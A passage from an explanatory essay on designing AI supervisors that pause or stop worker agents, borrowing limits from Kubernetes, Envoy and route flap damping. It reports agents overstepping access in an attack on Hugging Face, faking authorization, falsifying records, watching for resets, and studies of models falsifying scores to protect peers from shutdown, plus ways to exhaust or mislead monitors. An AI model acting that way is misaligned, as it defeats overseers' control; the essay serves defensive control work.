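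A milder stop sometimes wouldn't remove the danger. A worker that has taken control of the machine it runs on, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19, may be able to interfere with a pause or a refusal enforced on that machine. Shutting the machine down from outside is then safer, even if it destroys some evidence. Immediate termination is also right if the worker is doing irreversible harm, such as sending private files to a stranger, and a pause would take longer or might not hold.

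Termination can also be right when little is at stake. If a worker has just begun, or has saved all its progress and has no unfinished changes, ending the run may do no more harm than pausing it. If the worker has read hostile instructions, replacing it may even be better, because the new worker can start without them. The operator then needs only modest evidence to justify termination, as long as the new worker doesn't read the same instructions.

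## Limiting how many workers are stopped, and how often

A supervisor can have a plausible reason for each stop and still do serious damage by repeating the same mistake hundreds of times. During Azure's leap day outage, a cap on the number of servers under repair halted the cascade. Operators of large systems now commonly limit how many machines their software may remove, how fast it may do so, and how soon a machine may return. Some of these limits carry over to AI agents, but others depend on failed servers being harmless.

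### Limits on removing servers

Kubernetes manages programs across a cluster of machines, which it calls nodes. When a node stops responding, Kubernetes waits five minutes and then begins to evict the node's pods so that they can run elsewhere. Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives the default limits in version 1.36:

- Normally, Kubernetes evicts pods from no more than one node every 10 seconds.
- If at least 55 percent of the nodes in an availability zone look unhealthy at once, it slows down to one node every 100 seconds. In a cluster of 50 nodes or fewer, it stops evicting altogether.
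- If every node in one zone looks unhealthy but other zones still work, it goes back to the normal rate.
- If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, it evicts nothing.

Suppose a large cluster has a zone of 100 nodes, and 60 of them stop responding. At the normal rate, Kubernetes would empty all 60 in 10 minutes. At the reduced rate, it would take 100 minutes, which gives the network time to recover or an engineer time to investigate.

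Under the third rule, Kubernetes acts ten times faster when all 100 nodes are unhealthy than when 99 are. This is because a whole zone can fail at once, for example in a power cut, and its work then has to move to another zone. If every zone seems to have failed, there is nowhere to move the work, and Kubernetes then treats this as a fault in its own connection to the nodes.

Google's Borg similarly limits how fast it finds new places for programs from unreachable machines, because it can't distinguish a large-scale machine failure from a break in the network. Programs that are already running also continue if Borg's central controller fails.

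Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, limits the share of servers it ejects rather than how quickly it ejects them. By default, it ejects a server for 30 seconds after five errors in a row, but the settings in Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* cap ejections at 10 percent of the group. Envoy's *Outlier detection* explains that the software checks this cap before each ejection and leaves the server in use if too many others are already ejected. An operator can also set the probability that Envoy acts on a detection, which allows a new detector to be introduced gradually, starting at 5 percent, for example.

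Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes a further safeguard for when most servers look unhealthy. If fewer than half are available, Envoy ignores their health status and sends requests either to all of them or to none, whichever the operator has chosen. Sending requests to all makes sense if struggling servers still answer some of them, while sending none suits a service that tends to fail completely, since it takes the load off while the servers recover. Envoy doesn't enter this panic mode if reserve servers can carry the traffic. For example, with a quarter of the main servers and all of the reserves healthy, it sends 65 percent of the requests to the reserves.

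The outages described earlier illustrate two reasons for these limits. First, many simultaneous alarms usually have a shared cause, possibly the checker itself. Second, the remaining servers have to do the work of those removed. If servers run at 80 percent of their capacity, removing a tenth of them raises the load on the rest to 89 percent. Removing a quarter raises it to 107 percent, and the rest begin to fail too.

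### Ending an outage by ignoring the health checks

*We're Still Down* (Lexmond, 2023) describes an outage at a content delivery network, which serves files from machines close to users. The outage began during a scheduled load test for disaster recovery. Engineers reversed the test, but machines in more than one region kept recovering and failing again because the health checks sent all the traffic to whichever machines had just recovered, overloading them.

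Restarting machines didn't help, because requests flooded each region as it came back and some machines ran out of memory. A modest cut in traffic might not have helped either. Google gives the example of a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests per second and starts to crash at 11,000. Once it is crashing, reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy enough to handle requests, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

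The engineers tightened rate limits, turned off background downloads in the company's apps and added web servers. They also changed the health checks to "ignore reality," as Lexmond puts it, so that the load balancers spread connections across all the machines, including ones that had been failing. No recovering machine received more than its share. Lexmond credits this change with breaking the cycle, although the other measures presumably helped by reducing the load.

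The checks had been misleading partly because overloaded machines were dropping requests, including health checks, to protect themselves, so a busy machine could look broken. The team later improved the system so that machines no longer dropped health checks under load. It also made the system consider a machine's recent history as well as its latest result, and spread traffic evenly whenever too few machines looked healthy.

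An AI supervisor can have the same problem if it has more actions to review than it can handle. Some reviews then time out, and if a timeout counts as a failed check, the supervisor will stop more workers as it gets busier. If the stopped workers restart their tasks from the beginning, they create still more actions to review.

### Slowing down repeated stops

Flapping, as in Amazon's 2025 outage, happens when a server is close to the line between healthy and unhealthy, or when the health check is erratic. A common remedy is to require more than a single test result both to remove a server and to return it to service. In Penguin Solutions' *Auto Remediation Example*, a computing node has to fail an internet connection test twice before the software removes it. The node finishes its current job, restarts, and must pass its health checks again before it can take another job. Envoy can require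 several successful health checks in a row before it readmits a server that has failed too many.

Another remedy is to lengthen the exclusion each time. Envoy multiplies its 30-second exclusion by the number of times in a row it has ejected the server, up to five minutes. If a server failed again immediately whenever it returned, Envoy would eject it about 17 times in an hour, compared with 120 times if every exclusion lasted 30 seconds.

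Envoy also lowers the multiplier by one at each 10-second check that finds the server healthy, so the exclusion time drops from its longest to its shortest in only about 100 seconds. That is reasonable for a web server that has answered thousands of requests in the meantime. A worker that acts every 30 seconds would have taken only three actions, which is too few to judge it by, so its supervisor should count clean actions instead of seconds.

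The test a stopped worker must pass before returning also has to cover whatever went wrong. Envoy's documentation warns that a health check that doesn't test real traffic can bring a server back while that traffic is still failing. Similarly, a worker stopped for deleting other people's files could pass a test that only asks it to summarize a document.

### How flap damping cut off healthy routes

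Internet routers have used a more elaborate remedy, and its history is a warning to anyone writing rules for repeated stops. Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. When a connection goes down and comes back, routers pass on each change, and each router has to recalculate its routes. According to RIPE, a forum of European network operators, this load could make routers crash repeatedly in the early 1990s. Engineers responded in 1993 with route flap damping, in which routers temporarily ignore a route that changes too often.

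A router gives each route a penalty score. Every change adds a fixed amount, and the score then decays by half in each half-life *H*. If the score rises above the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route until the score falls to a lower reuse level *R*. From a score of *P*, this takes

*H* × log₂(*P*/*R*).

Under Cisco's default settings, each withdrawal of a route adds 1,000 to its penalty, the suppress threshold is 2,000, the reuse level is 750 and the half-life is 15 minutes. Three withdrawals in quick succession bring the penalty to 3,000, which has to halve twice to reach 750, so the route is out of use for 30 minutes. If the withdrawals are two minutes apart, some of the penalty decays in between and the exclusion lasts about 28 minutes. Under the recommendations RIPE published in 2001, changes during the exclusion add to the penalty, so a route has to become stable before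 it can return.

Route flap damping combines all the remedies for flapping in one number. Routers use separate thresholds for removing and restoring a route, keep routes that fail often out for longer, and gradually give less weight to old failures. The original standard, *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), set the goal of doing this without delaying the recovery of generally well-behaved routes.

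Damping failed to meet that goal. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that a route withdrawn only once and then announced again could be out of use for up to an hour. When a destination disappears, routers don't all learn at once that it has gone. Each tries other routes through its neighbors, which may also depend on the lost connection, and announces every new attempt. A distant router therefore sees a burst of changes from a single event.

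In one example, five routers are connected to one another, and a sixth, X, can reach the destination only through one of them. A single withdrawal causes X to receive three announcements of replacement routes and then a withdrawal. The penalty at X rises to almost 2,500, which exceeds Cisco's threshold. When the destination comes back, X ignores it for at least 15 minutes. Under the default settings of another manufacturer, Juniper, the threshold is 3,000, and the destination's return adds enough to the penalty to exceed it. Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect in a laboratory network of four real routers.

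More connections between networks gave routers more alternative routes to try, so damping penalized some destinations because they were well connected. In 2006, RIPE advised operators to turn damping off because it did more harm than good.

It returned with higher thresholds. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, an internet standards document also known as RFC 7196, used a week of measurements from 2010 to compare them:

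| Suppress threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared nine in ten of the suppressed address blocks and kept about two-fifths of the benefit. This was possible because 3 percent of the blocks caused 36 percent of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators, but told manufacturers to keep the defaults to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them. An operator who turned damping on without adjusting it therefore still got a setting that the standard described as too aggressive.

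An AI supervisor could repeat this mistake with a worker that coordinates others. Suppose one of 20 sub-agents mentions a suspicious file in its report. The coordinator quotes the report in a plan and sends the plan to the other sub-agents. If the supervisor flags each of these messages, the coordinator collects several flags for one event, and the more sub-agents it has, the more flags it collects. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring changes that follow the typical pattern of routers working through their alternatives, and this solved the problem in every network layout they studied. A supervisor can similarly trace related flags to their source and count them as one.

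Pelsser and colleagues also suggested a mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes, so that operators can see whom a setting would affect. They noted that an attacker can fake instability to get a victim's routes suppressed. An attacker might likewise put text on a web page that makes every worker that reads it look dangerous, so that the supervisor stops them.

### When a mass alarm is true

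Kubernetes can reasonably do nothing when every node looks dead because, if they really are dead, they do no further damage and no healthy machine is left to take over their work. By contrast, a misbehaving AI worker keeps acting, and many can misbehave together.

About 1,200 agents were on OpenAI's message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Envoy's 10 percent limit would have allowed a supervisor to stop about 120 agents. Even if it had stopped only attackers, about 580 of them would have continued.

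Those agents might also have noticed if some of them were stopped. METR found that they had built automatic monitoring that alerted the message board to waves of resets in their containers, the isolated environments in which they ran. Unlike servers, workers that see others disappear can copy their files elsewhere or hide what they are doing, which is a reason to stop a misbehaving group all at once.

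A percentage limit also depends on which agents are counted in the total. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, across several models, and the 1,200 were only the ones that used the board. If 10,000 had been running at the time, a 10 percent limit would have allowed 1,000 stops, enough for every attacker. Kubernetes counts unhealthy nodes by zone because the machines in a zone can lose their connection together. For AI workers, the relevant groups are those that share something that could mislead them all. Grouping by model would not have been enough in this case, because agents running on two models took part.

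The limit should be a number of workers rather than a percentage. A percentage matters for servers because the remaining servers have to carry the load. Terminating a worker usually doesn't overload the others, so the damage from false stops depends mainly on the number of false stops.

Envoy can run a common kind of server check that compares each server's success rate with the group average and ejects those that are far below it. If all the servers fail equally, none stands out, so none is ejected. This helps prevent mass removals, but a supervisor that looks for workers behaving unlike their peers would detect little wrong once most of them had joined an attack, because the outliers would be the few that refused to take part.

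### What to do at the limit

Suppose a supervisor watches 200 workers and may terminate only five an hour by itself. It then flags 120 of them within ten minutes. It could terminate all 120 despite the limit, terminate five and let the other 115 continue, or terminate five, freeze the other 115 and call a person. Freezing a worker pauses it and cuts off its access to tools and credentials.

The table below uses the figures from the earlier comparison of responses: $5,000 of harm from a misbehaving worker, of which termination prevents 95 percent and a pause 90 percent, and a cost of $400 or $40 if the worker was harmless. For simplicity, either all 120 flags are correct or none are:

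| Response | Total cost if the alarm is true | Total cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate all 120 | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Terminate 5, let 115 continue | $576,250 | $2,000 |
| Terminate 5, freeze 115 | $58,750 | $6,600 |

Freezing has the lowest average cost if the chance that the alarm is true is between about 0.9 and 59 percent. When a supervisor has just flagged more than half its fleet, the chance will usually be in that range, because a faulty supervisor and a real mass event are both plausible. Keeping a strict limit is best only below that range, when the alarm is almost certainly false. Above 59 percent, terminating all the workers is cheaper on average, but it saves at most $28,750 compared with freezing, and it costs $41,400 more if the alarm is false.

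These figures are right only if the freeze holds, which it may not if workers have taken over the machines they run on. They are also right only if freezing 115 workers is 115 times as bad as freezing one, but if the workers together answer customers or run a factory, freezing most of them causes an outage. The operator should decide in advance whether to let all the workers continue in that case, which is the same choice as with Envoy's panic mode. Letting them continue is reasonable if the worst a worker can do is give a bad answer, but not if it can delete customers' data.

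A fixed limit without a freeze could also let a worker avoid being stopped by causing false alarms about others until the supervisor has used up its stops. This tactic doesn't work if the supervisor can still freeze workers after reaching the limit.

### Faulty supervisor or real event

Whoever answers the call has to find out quickly whether the workers or the supervisor has gone wrong. The fastest way is often to read the records of a few frozen workers chosen at random. Five records may be enough if the flagged actions are clearly harmless or clearly theft.

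A second detector helps if it works differently from the first. If the supervisor reads commands, the second detector might check network traffic or the credentials each worker has used. Suppose it confirms 80 percent of misbehaving workers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless ones. A misbehaving worker is then 16 times as likely to be confirmed as a harmless one. If the detector confirms two workers, the odds that both are misbehaving rather than both harmless rise by a factor of 256, provided that its errors on them are unrelated. Another copy of the supervisor's model with the same instructions would probably repeat the supervisor's mistake.

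Staff can also test the supervisor on recorded actions that people have labeled. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, it should flag none or one of 100 harmless actions, and it has less than a 1 percent chance of flagging three or more. If it flags 30, it is faulty. The test should also include some harmful actions, in case the supervisor has begun to flag everything or almost nothing.

A supervisor that passes this test may still be faulty, because recordings wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only live checks, like the late network settings in Amazon's outage. An operator can detect such a fault by keeping a few decoys in the fleet, simple scripts that take harmless actions through the same channels as real workers. If the supervisor suddenly flags the decoys too, the problem is in the supervisor or its data.

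A recent change is another clue. If the flags began minutes after an update to the supervisor and affect workers on unrelated tasks, the update is the most likely cause. Staff can have the old version review the same actions, but if it clears them, the new version may be catching misbehavior that the old one missed, so someone still has to read a few records. Changes to the workers matter just as much, because a new model or a new line in their shared instructions can make many of them misbehave within minutes. A sudden start therefore doesn't prove that the alarm is false.

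If the flagged workers all use one message board or have read the same file, and similar workers without access to it are not flagged, the problem is probably real, or else the file contains text that confuses the supervisor. If the workers have only the supervisor in common, the supervisor is probably making a mistake.

### A rule for 200 workers

A limit should be high enough that ordinary stops rarely exceed it. Suppose each of the 200 workers takes an action every 30 seconds. A run of 300 actions then lasts two and a half hours, and the fleet completes 80 runs an hour. The running-total test described earlier would wrongly stop a little under 1 percent of harmless runs of this length, or about 0.8 an hour. If one run in 1,000 misbehaves, the total rises to about 0.9 stops an hour. If the stops are independent, more than five in the same hour would happen by chance only about three times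 a year, so five an hour is a sensible limit.

A complete rule could look like this:

1. **Limit.** The supervisor may pause or terminate up to five workers in any 60 minutes, and up to 40 in any 24 hours, without asking a person. Refusals of single actions don't count.
2. **At the limit.** The supervisor may no longer terminate workers, but it may freeze as many as it flags. It calls a person, stops new workers from starting, and closes any message channel or shared folder that several flagged workers have in common.
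3. **Hold time.** A frozen worker stays frozen for at least 30 minutes. The time doubles if the supervisor freezes it again during the same task, and after the third freeze a person decides whether the task should continue. If nobody answers the call within 10 minutes, it goes to someone else.
4. **Return.** A person must first repair the supervisor or remove whatever misled the workers. Ten workers then return, and the supervisor reviews all their actions before they run. If at least six of the ten complete 50 actions without a flag, the next 40 return under the same conditions, and then the rest.

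The daily limit catches moderate faults. A supervisor that wrongly stopped four workers every hour would never reach the hourly limit but would stop 96 a day, compared with about 21 in normal operation. The daily limit would alert someone after 10 hours.

The call should be a single message that gives the number of frozen workers and anything they share. In the outage Lexmond describes, alerts flooded the team's channel, and the engineers were slow to realize how large the incident was.

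Envoy readmits ejected servers automatically after a set time, but a frozen worker does not return just because time has passed. A server that is still broken fails a few more requests before Envoy ejects it again, whereas a worker that is still misbehaving could do irreversible harm with its first action.

At the same error rates as before, a harmless worker has about an 82 percent chance of passing the test for return, which requires completing 50 actions without a flag, so if all ten workers are harmless, at least six will pass about 98 percent of the time. A misbehaving worker whose actions are dangerous one time in ten has about a 1 percent chance of passing. Any worker that fails stays frozen until a person has looked at its record. Returning the workers in groups also protects the services they use, which might be overloaded if 120 workers resumed at once.

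An operator with a different fleet has to recalculate the limits from its own rate of stops. The limits don't grow in proportion to the number of workers, because random variation in the number of stops grows more slowly than the average. A fleet of 2,000 similar workers would have about 9 stops in a normal hour, and it would be about as unlikely to reach an hourly limit of 20 by chance as a fleet of 200 would be to reach a limit of five. Multiplying the smaller fleet's limit by ten would give 50, and a faulty supervisor could then terminate 50 harmless workers every hour before anyone had to review the stops.

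## Who may stop whom, and who checks the supervisor

A stop limit restrains the supervisor but not agents that nobody appointed as supervisors. One worker can stop another by deleting its files, crashing a service it needs, or telling it to stop. An operator therefore has to decide in advance whose orders agents should obey.

### Stops by other workers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked without a supervisor, so they made up their own rules. METR found that they used orders such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared systems, with mixed results. One agent had found email credentials in a system it could control, and asked on the message board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds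 to object. None replied in time, so it went ahead.

The same kind of order also helped the attack. OpenAI describes an agent that told the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset out of Hugging Face, and they waited. Another agent hesitated because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and a peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents ignored requests to pause. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some also pretended to have authorization.

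No agent alerted a person, not even those that refused to take part or worked against the others. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The best argument for letting a worker stop a peer is that the worker may be the only witness. OpenAI learned of the break-in more than a week after it began, though hundreds of agents had known about it from the start. If a worker sees a peer copying private files to a public website, crashing the transfer might prevent harm that stopping the peer later could not undo.

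A worker usually sees only part of what a peer is doing, so it can mistake an approved backup for theft. Mistakes also add up when every agent may stop every other. Suppose each of 1,199 peers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly judging a harmless agent to be dangerous. If any of them may stop it, and their errors are independent, the agent has about a 70 percent chance of being wrongly stopped. A hijacked worker could also stop honest ones, and two workers that suspect each other could shut each other down, as GitHub's paired servers did.

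The rules that developers give their models also favor restraint. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude to report rogue behavior by other AIs to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. It also asks Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gives vigilantism as an example. Sabotaging a peer's work would be hard to reconcile with either document.

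A worker agent should be allowed to report a peer and refuse to cooperate with it, but not to stop it. This requires a reporting tool that alerts both the supervisor and a person. If the report is credible, the supervisor can pause the peer within seconds. A false report leads at worst to a pause, and the operator still hears about problems early from the agents that see them.

### When the supervisor is too lenient

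A supervisor may be too lenient toward work it recognizes as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks. Each model judged the same action both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up in a conversation where the action appeared as the model's own work. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that carried out planted hostile instructions when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own work.

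The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when another model or a person had. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce it. Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference, so the problem seems to come from continuing the same conversation. A supervisor that reviews another agent's actions in a fresh conversation should avoid most of it. A test on prepared examples can miss the problem because the supervisor didn't produce those examples.

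There is less evidence that a supervisor goes easy on other models from its own family. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models prefer text from similar models, but preferring a model's writing is different from excusing its misconduct. An operator can test for this by planting known misbehavior by workers from the supervisor's family and from another family, then comparing how often the supervisor misses it. With 100 cases from each family, miss rates of 10 and 20 percent would be just far enough apart to be unlikely by chance.

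A supervisor may also be reluctant to shut down another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026), tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from the same year, describes the six scenarios. In one, a model had to score 20 answers by another agent, which would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold. The answers were poor enough to fail. The model was also given a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarized how well the two agents had worked together.

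Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent. Yet all eight models sometimes did so by falsifying results or undermining the shutdown or human oversight. They protected cooperative agents more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, but also protected agents they recognized as uncooperative.

The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a supervisor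 in ordinary use would protect a worker.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the agent and the employee. This result fits a general aversion to harming other agents better than it fits loyalty among AIs. The original researchers had suggested that aversion as a possible explanation in another Fortune article (2026).

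In these tests, the model knew its history with the other agent and the consequences of a low score. A supervisor rarely needs to know either. It can judge whether an action was authorized, and an ordinary program can compare the result with the threshold and carry out the stop. Some models, especially the two Claude models, openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal does less harm than a falsified score, as long as the operator treats it as a supervisor failure and sends the case elsewhere instead of treating the worker as cleared.

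### When someone deceives the supervisor

During testing, Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved. Deception can also get an honest worker stopped, for example if someone forges a stop order or plants false evidence.

On July 13, an agent on OpenAI's message board accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off a response it had not intended. Agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 posted keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. METR found one agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

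Operators should sign stop orders too. The software that enforces the stop should check the signatures, because an agent could forget to. A signature proves only who sent an order, and a supervisor that has read false evidence will sign a mistaken stop. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own records, so the supervisor should get its evidence from systems that worker agents can't write to.

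### A checker that doubts itself first

A supervisor can also be wrong because it is overloaded or faulty, like the health checkers in several of the outages described earlier. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe a remedy developed at HashiCorp, a company that makes software for managing servers. HashiCorp's products used a method called SWIM, in which servers check one another:

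1. About once a second, each server sends a message to another and waits for a reply.
2. If no reply arrives, it asks several other servers to try.
3. If they also fail, it tells the group that it suspects the silent server.
4. If nobody refutes the suspicion in time, the group treats the server as failed.

This goes wrong when the checking server is itself slow. It may not process a reply that has already arrived, or may read the refutation too late. In one experiment with 100 virtual machines, overloading a single machine caused false reports of failure. Overloading four produced hundreds of false reports in which both the reporting machine and the one it reported were healthy.

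Lifeguard makes three changes. First, each server keeps a score of its own health, from 0 (good) to 8 (bad). The score rises by one when a check fails, when an expected message from a helper doesn't arrive, or when the server has to refute a suspicion about itself. It falls by one after a successful check. The server multiplies its normal waiting time by the score plus one, so it waits up to nine times as long for a reply when it may itself be at fault.

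Second, a server waits longer before declaring another one failed unless others independently report the same suspicion. In a group of 128 with the settings below, the wait starts at about 63 seconds and drops to 37, 21 and then 11 seconds as three more reports arrive. A slow server that isn't receiving the others' reports keeps waiting. Third, servers tell a suspect as early as possible that it is under suspicion, so that it can respond.

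HashiCorp tested the changes on 128 copies of its software and repeatedly paused up to 32 of them:

| Version | False reports of failure | False reports by healthy servers | Median time to detect a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 339,002 | 1,326 | 12.44 s |
| Self-health score only | 229,574 | 436 | 12.42 s |
| Adjustable suspicion wait only | 10,174 | 89 | 12.42 s |
| Early notice only | 318,935 | 591 | 12.45 s |
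| All three | 5,193 | 25 | 12.45 s |

Together, the changes eliminated 98.5 percent of the false reports without slowing typical detection, though the slowest one in 1,000 detections took about 21 seconds instead of 19. Most of the improvement came from the adjustable wait, which uses agreement from other servers as a sign that the checker itself is working.

An AI supervisor could keep a similar score, adding a point whenever a review times out, a person overturns a flag, or the supervisor flags a decoy known to be harmless, and subtracting one for each correct answer on a test case. A supervisor with a high score should still act without delay, because a misbehaving worker keeps acting in the meantime, but it should pause workers it would normally terminate and call a person. It should pause a worker before notifying it, because a warning could give a misbehaving worker time to hide what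 it has done.

Having the same supervisor repeat a review may add little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an Anthropic monitor missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Repeating the review could have helped only with the 12 it caught in some trials. Repeated reviews also won't reveal a supervisor that is fast and consistent but biased, so an operator still needs planted test cases and human review.

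### When the supervisor goes silent

Engineers call a system "fail-open" if it keeps running when its safeguard stops working, and "fail-closed" if it halts. Neither is right for every worker. Suppose pausing a well-behaved worker costs $1 a minute, and one worker in 1,000 is misbehaving. If the supervisor stops responding, pausing all the workers is better on average only if a misbehaving one would do more than $999 of harm a minute.

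That figure assumes that the silence has nothing to do with the workers. If the supervisor goes silent for only one worker, the worker may have caused it. If that is true one time in ten, pausing is worthwhile once the harm exceeds $9 a minute. An operator can set the default according to what each worker can do:

| What the worker can do | What happens during the silence |
|---|---|
| Read files, or edit files that version control can restore | It continues, and the supervisor reviews its actions later |
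| Change shared systems in ways that someone can undo with some effort | It finishes the current step and pauses |
| Send data outside, delete the only copy of something, or use powerful credentials | The software refuses these actions immediately |
| Run a critical service, or make a change that is dangerous to leave half finished | It continues to a safe point agreed in advance, and the system calls a person |

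A worker that can do several of these things may keep its harmless permissions and lose only the dangerous ones. Silence should never count as approval for an action that needs review. The agent that gave its peers 40 seconds to object treated their silence as approval.

The worker shouldn't be responsible for noticing that the supervisor has gone silent, since it has a task to finish. One solution is to give the worker credentials that expire after a few minutes unless the supervisor renews them. If the supervisor fails, the worker loses its access even if nobody sends a stop order. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to apply this idea to hardware by making AI chips run only with valid authorization.

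### Who holds which power

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in warns that agents may attack the systems meant to control them, and recommends several independent safeguards. The supervisor should therefore have its own credentials and be able to stop a worker from outside the machine on which the worker runs. No single agent or person should hold all the powers:

| Power | Who may use it |
|---|---|
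| Refuse an action | The supervisor |
| Pause a worker | The supervisor, the worker's owner or the person on call |
| Terminate a worker | The person on call, or the supervisor within its stop limit if a pause would not prevent serious harm |
| Restart a worker | A person who has reviewed the evidence and does not depend on the task's success |
| Change the supervisor's rules or turn it off | Two people together, and never a worker or the supervisor itself |

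Almost anyone responsible for a worker may pause it, because a mistaken pause does little harm, while restarting a dangerous worker may do a lot. The owner, meaning the person or team that gave the worker its task, knows what it was allowed to do but also wants the task finished, so someone else should decide whether it resumes.

Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets operators halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Halting more of the system should require more authority. For example, one person acting alone might be allowed to halt a session, but not every agent in a company unless serious harm is already under way.

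After the break-in, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Lower-risk security tests were not cleared automatically, and safety research had priority for moving to the new environments. This is slower than restarting everything after one repair, which OpenAI had tried in early July. That time, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

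For every stop, the operator should record:

- the worker's recent actions and the evidence that led to the flag
- the version of the supervisor, its instructions, its score and the threshold
- who or what ordered the stop, and when it was ordered and took effect
- the saved state, the credentials revoked and any actions still under way
- the later verdict on whether the stop was correct, and who reached it

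The log should be stored where neither the worker nor the supervisor can change it. Otherwise, a supervisor that has made a mistake or come under an attacker's control could hide the evidence.

The owner should receive the reason for a stop immediately and have a quick way to contest it. At a precision of 17 percent, 83 of every 100 stopped workers are harmless. If pausing a worker costs $1 a minute, each hour those 83 stay paused wastes about $5,000. The reviewer should be a person who did not order the stop. An AI can summarize the record for the reviewer, but it should work in a fresh conversation, since a supervisor asked to reconsider its own decision might show the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

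The worker's explanation can be useful evidence, for example if it points to a message in which the user gave permission. The reviewer should check that message in the original log, because a persuasive explanation alone doesn't show the worker had permission. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the case should go to someone else while the worker stays paused. Each verdict also becomes a labeled case for measuring the supervisor's precision.

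### Whether to remove the person

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, people still carry out the stop, but the company's stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI told two members of Congress on September 2 that its engineers were building this capability.

Speed is the obvious reason to remove the person from the decision, since a fast worker agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the alert. People also make mistakes under pressure or out of habit, while an automatic rule does not become more lenient when a deadline is close. People approve dangerous commands after dozens of routine prompts, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after a correct alert on June 27.

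The main reason to keep a person involved is that the supervisor can make mistakes. An automatic shutdown can repeat one mistake across thousands of worker agents, and anyone who learns how to trigger it can use it to disable them. OpenAI's monitoring also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which, as Fortune (2026) notes, does not always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

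Technology commentator Alex Goryachev raises a different objection, that a private company is setting on its own the conditions for shutdown. This also applies to the current procedure, in which OpenAI decides when its staff must act. The company could partly address the objection by publishing the conditions, the number of automatic stops and the share that reviewers later overturned.

Most of the disagreement goes away if "shutdown" means a pause. The supervisor can then act at once, and a person can decide later, with less urgency, whether to resume or terminate the work. Speed is a strong reason to automate the pause, but it is no reason to automate the restart and rarely justifies automatic termination. For the few cases where a pause would be too slow or would not keep the agent stopped, the operator should define narrow conditions for automatic termination in advance and test them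 on recorded runs.

A person who can only confirm what the supervisor has done adds little protection. The person on call needs the authority to release the worker agents, enough evidence to disagree with the supervisor, and few enough cases to study each one.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to override the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated results too much. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so the article usually doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

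Under the original Act, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should confirm which date now applies to their type of system. A separate power covers general-purpose models, which most workers run on. Since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web, the Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw or recall such a model from the EU market.

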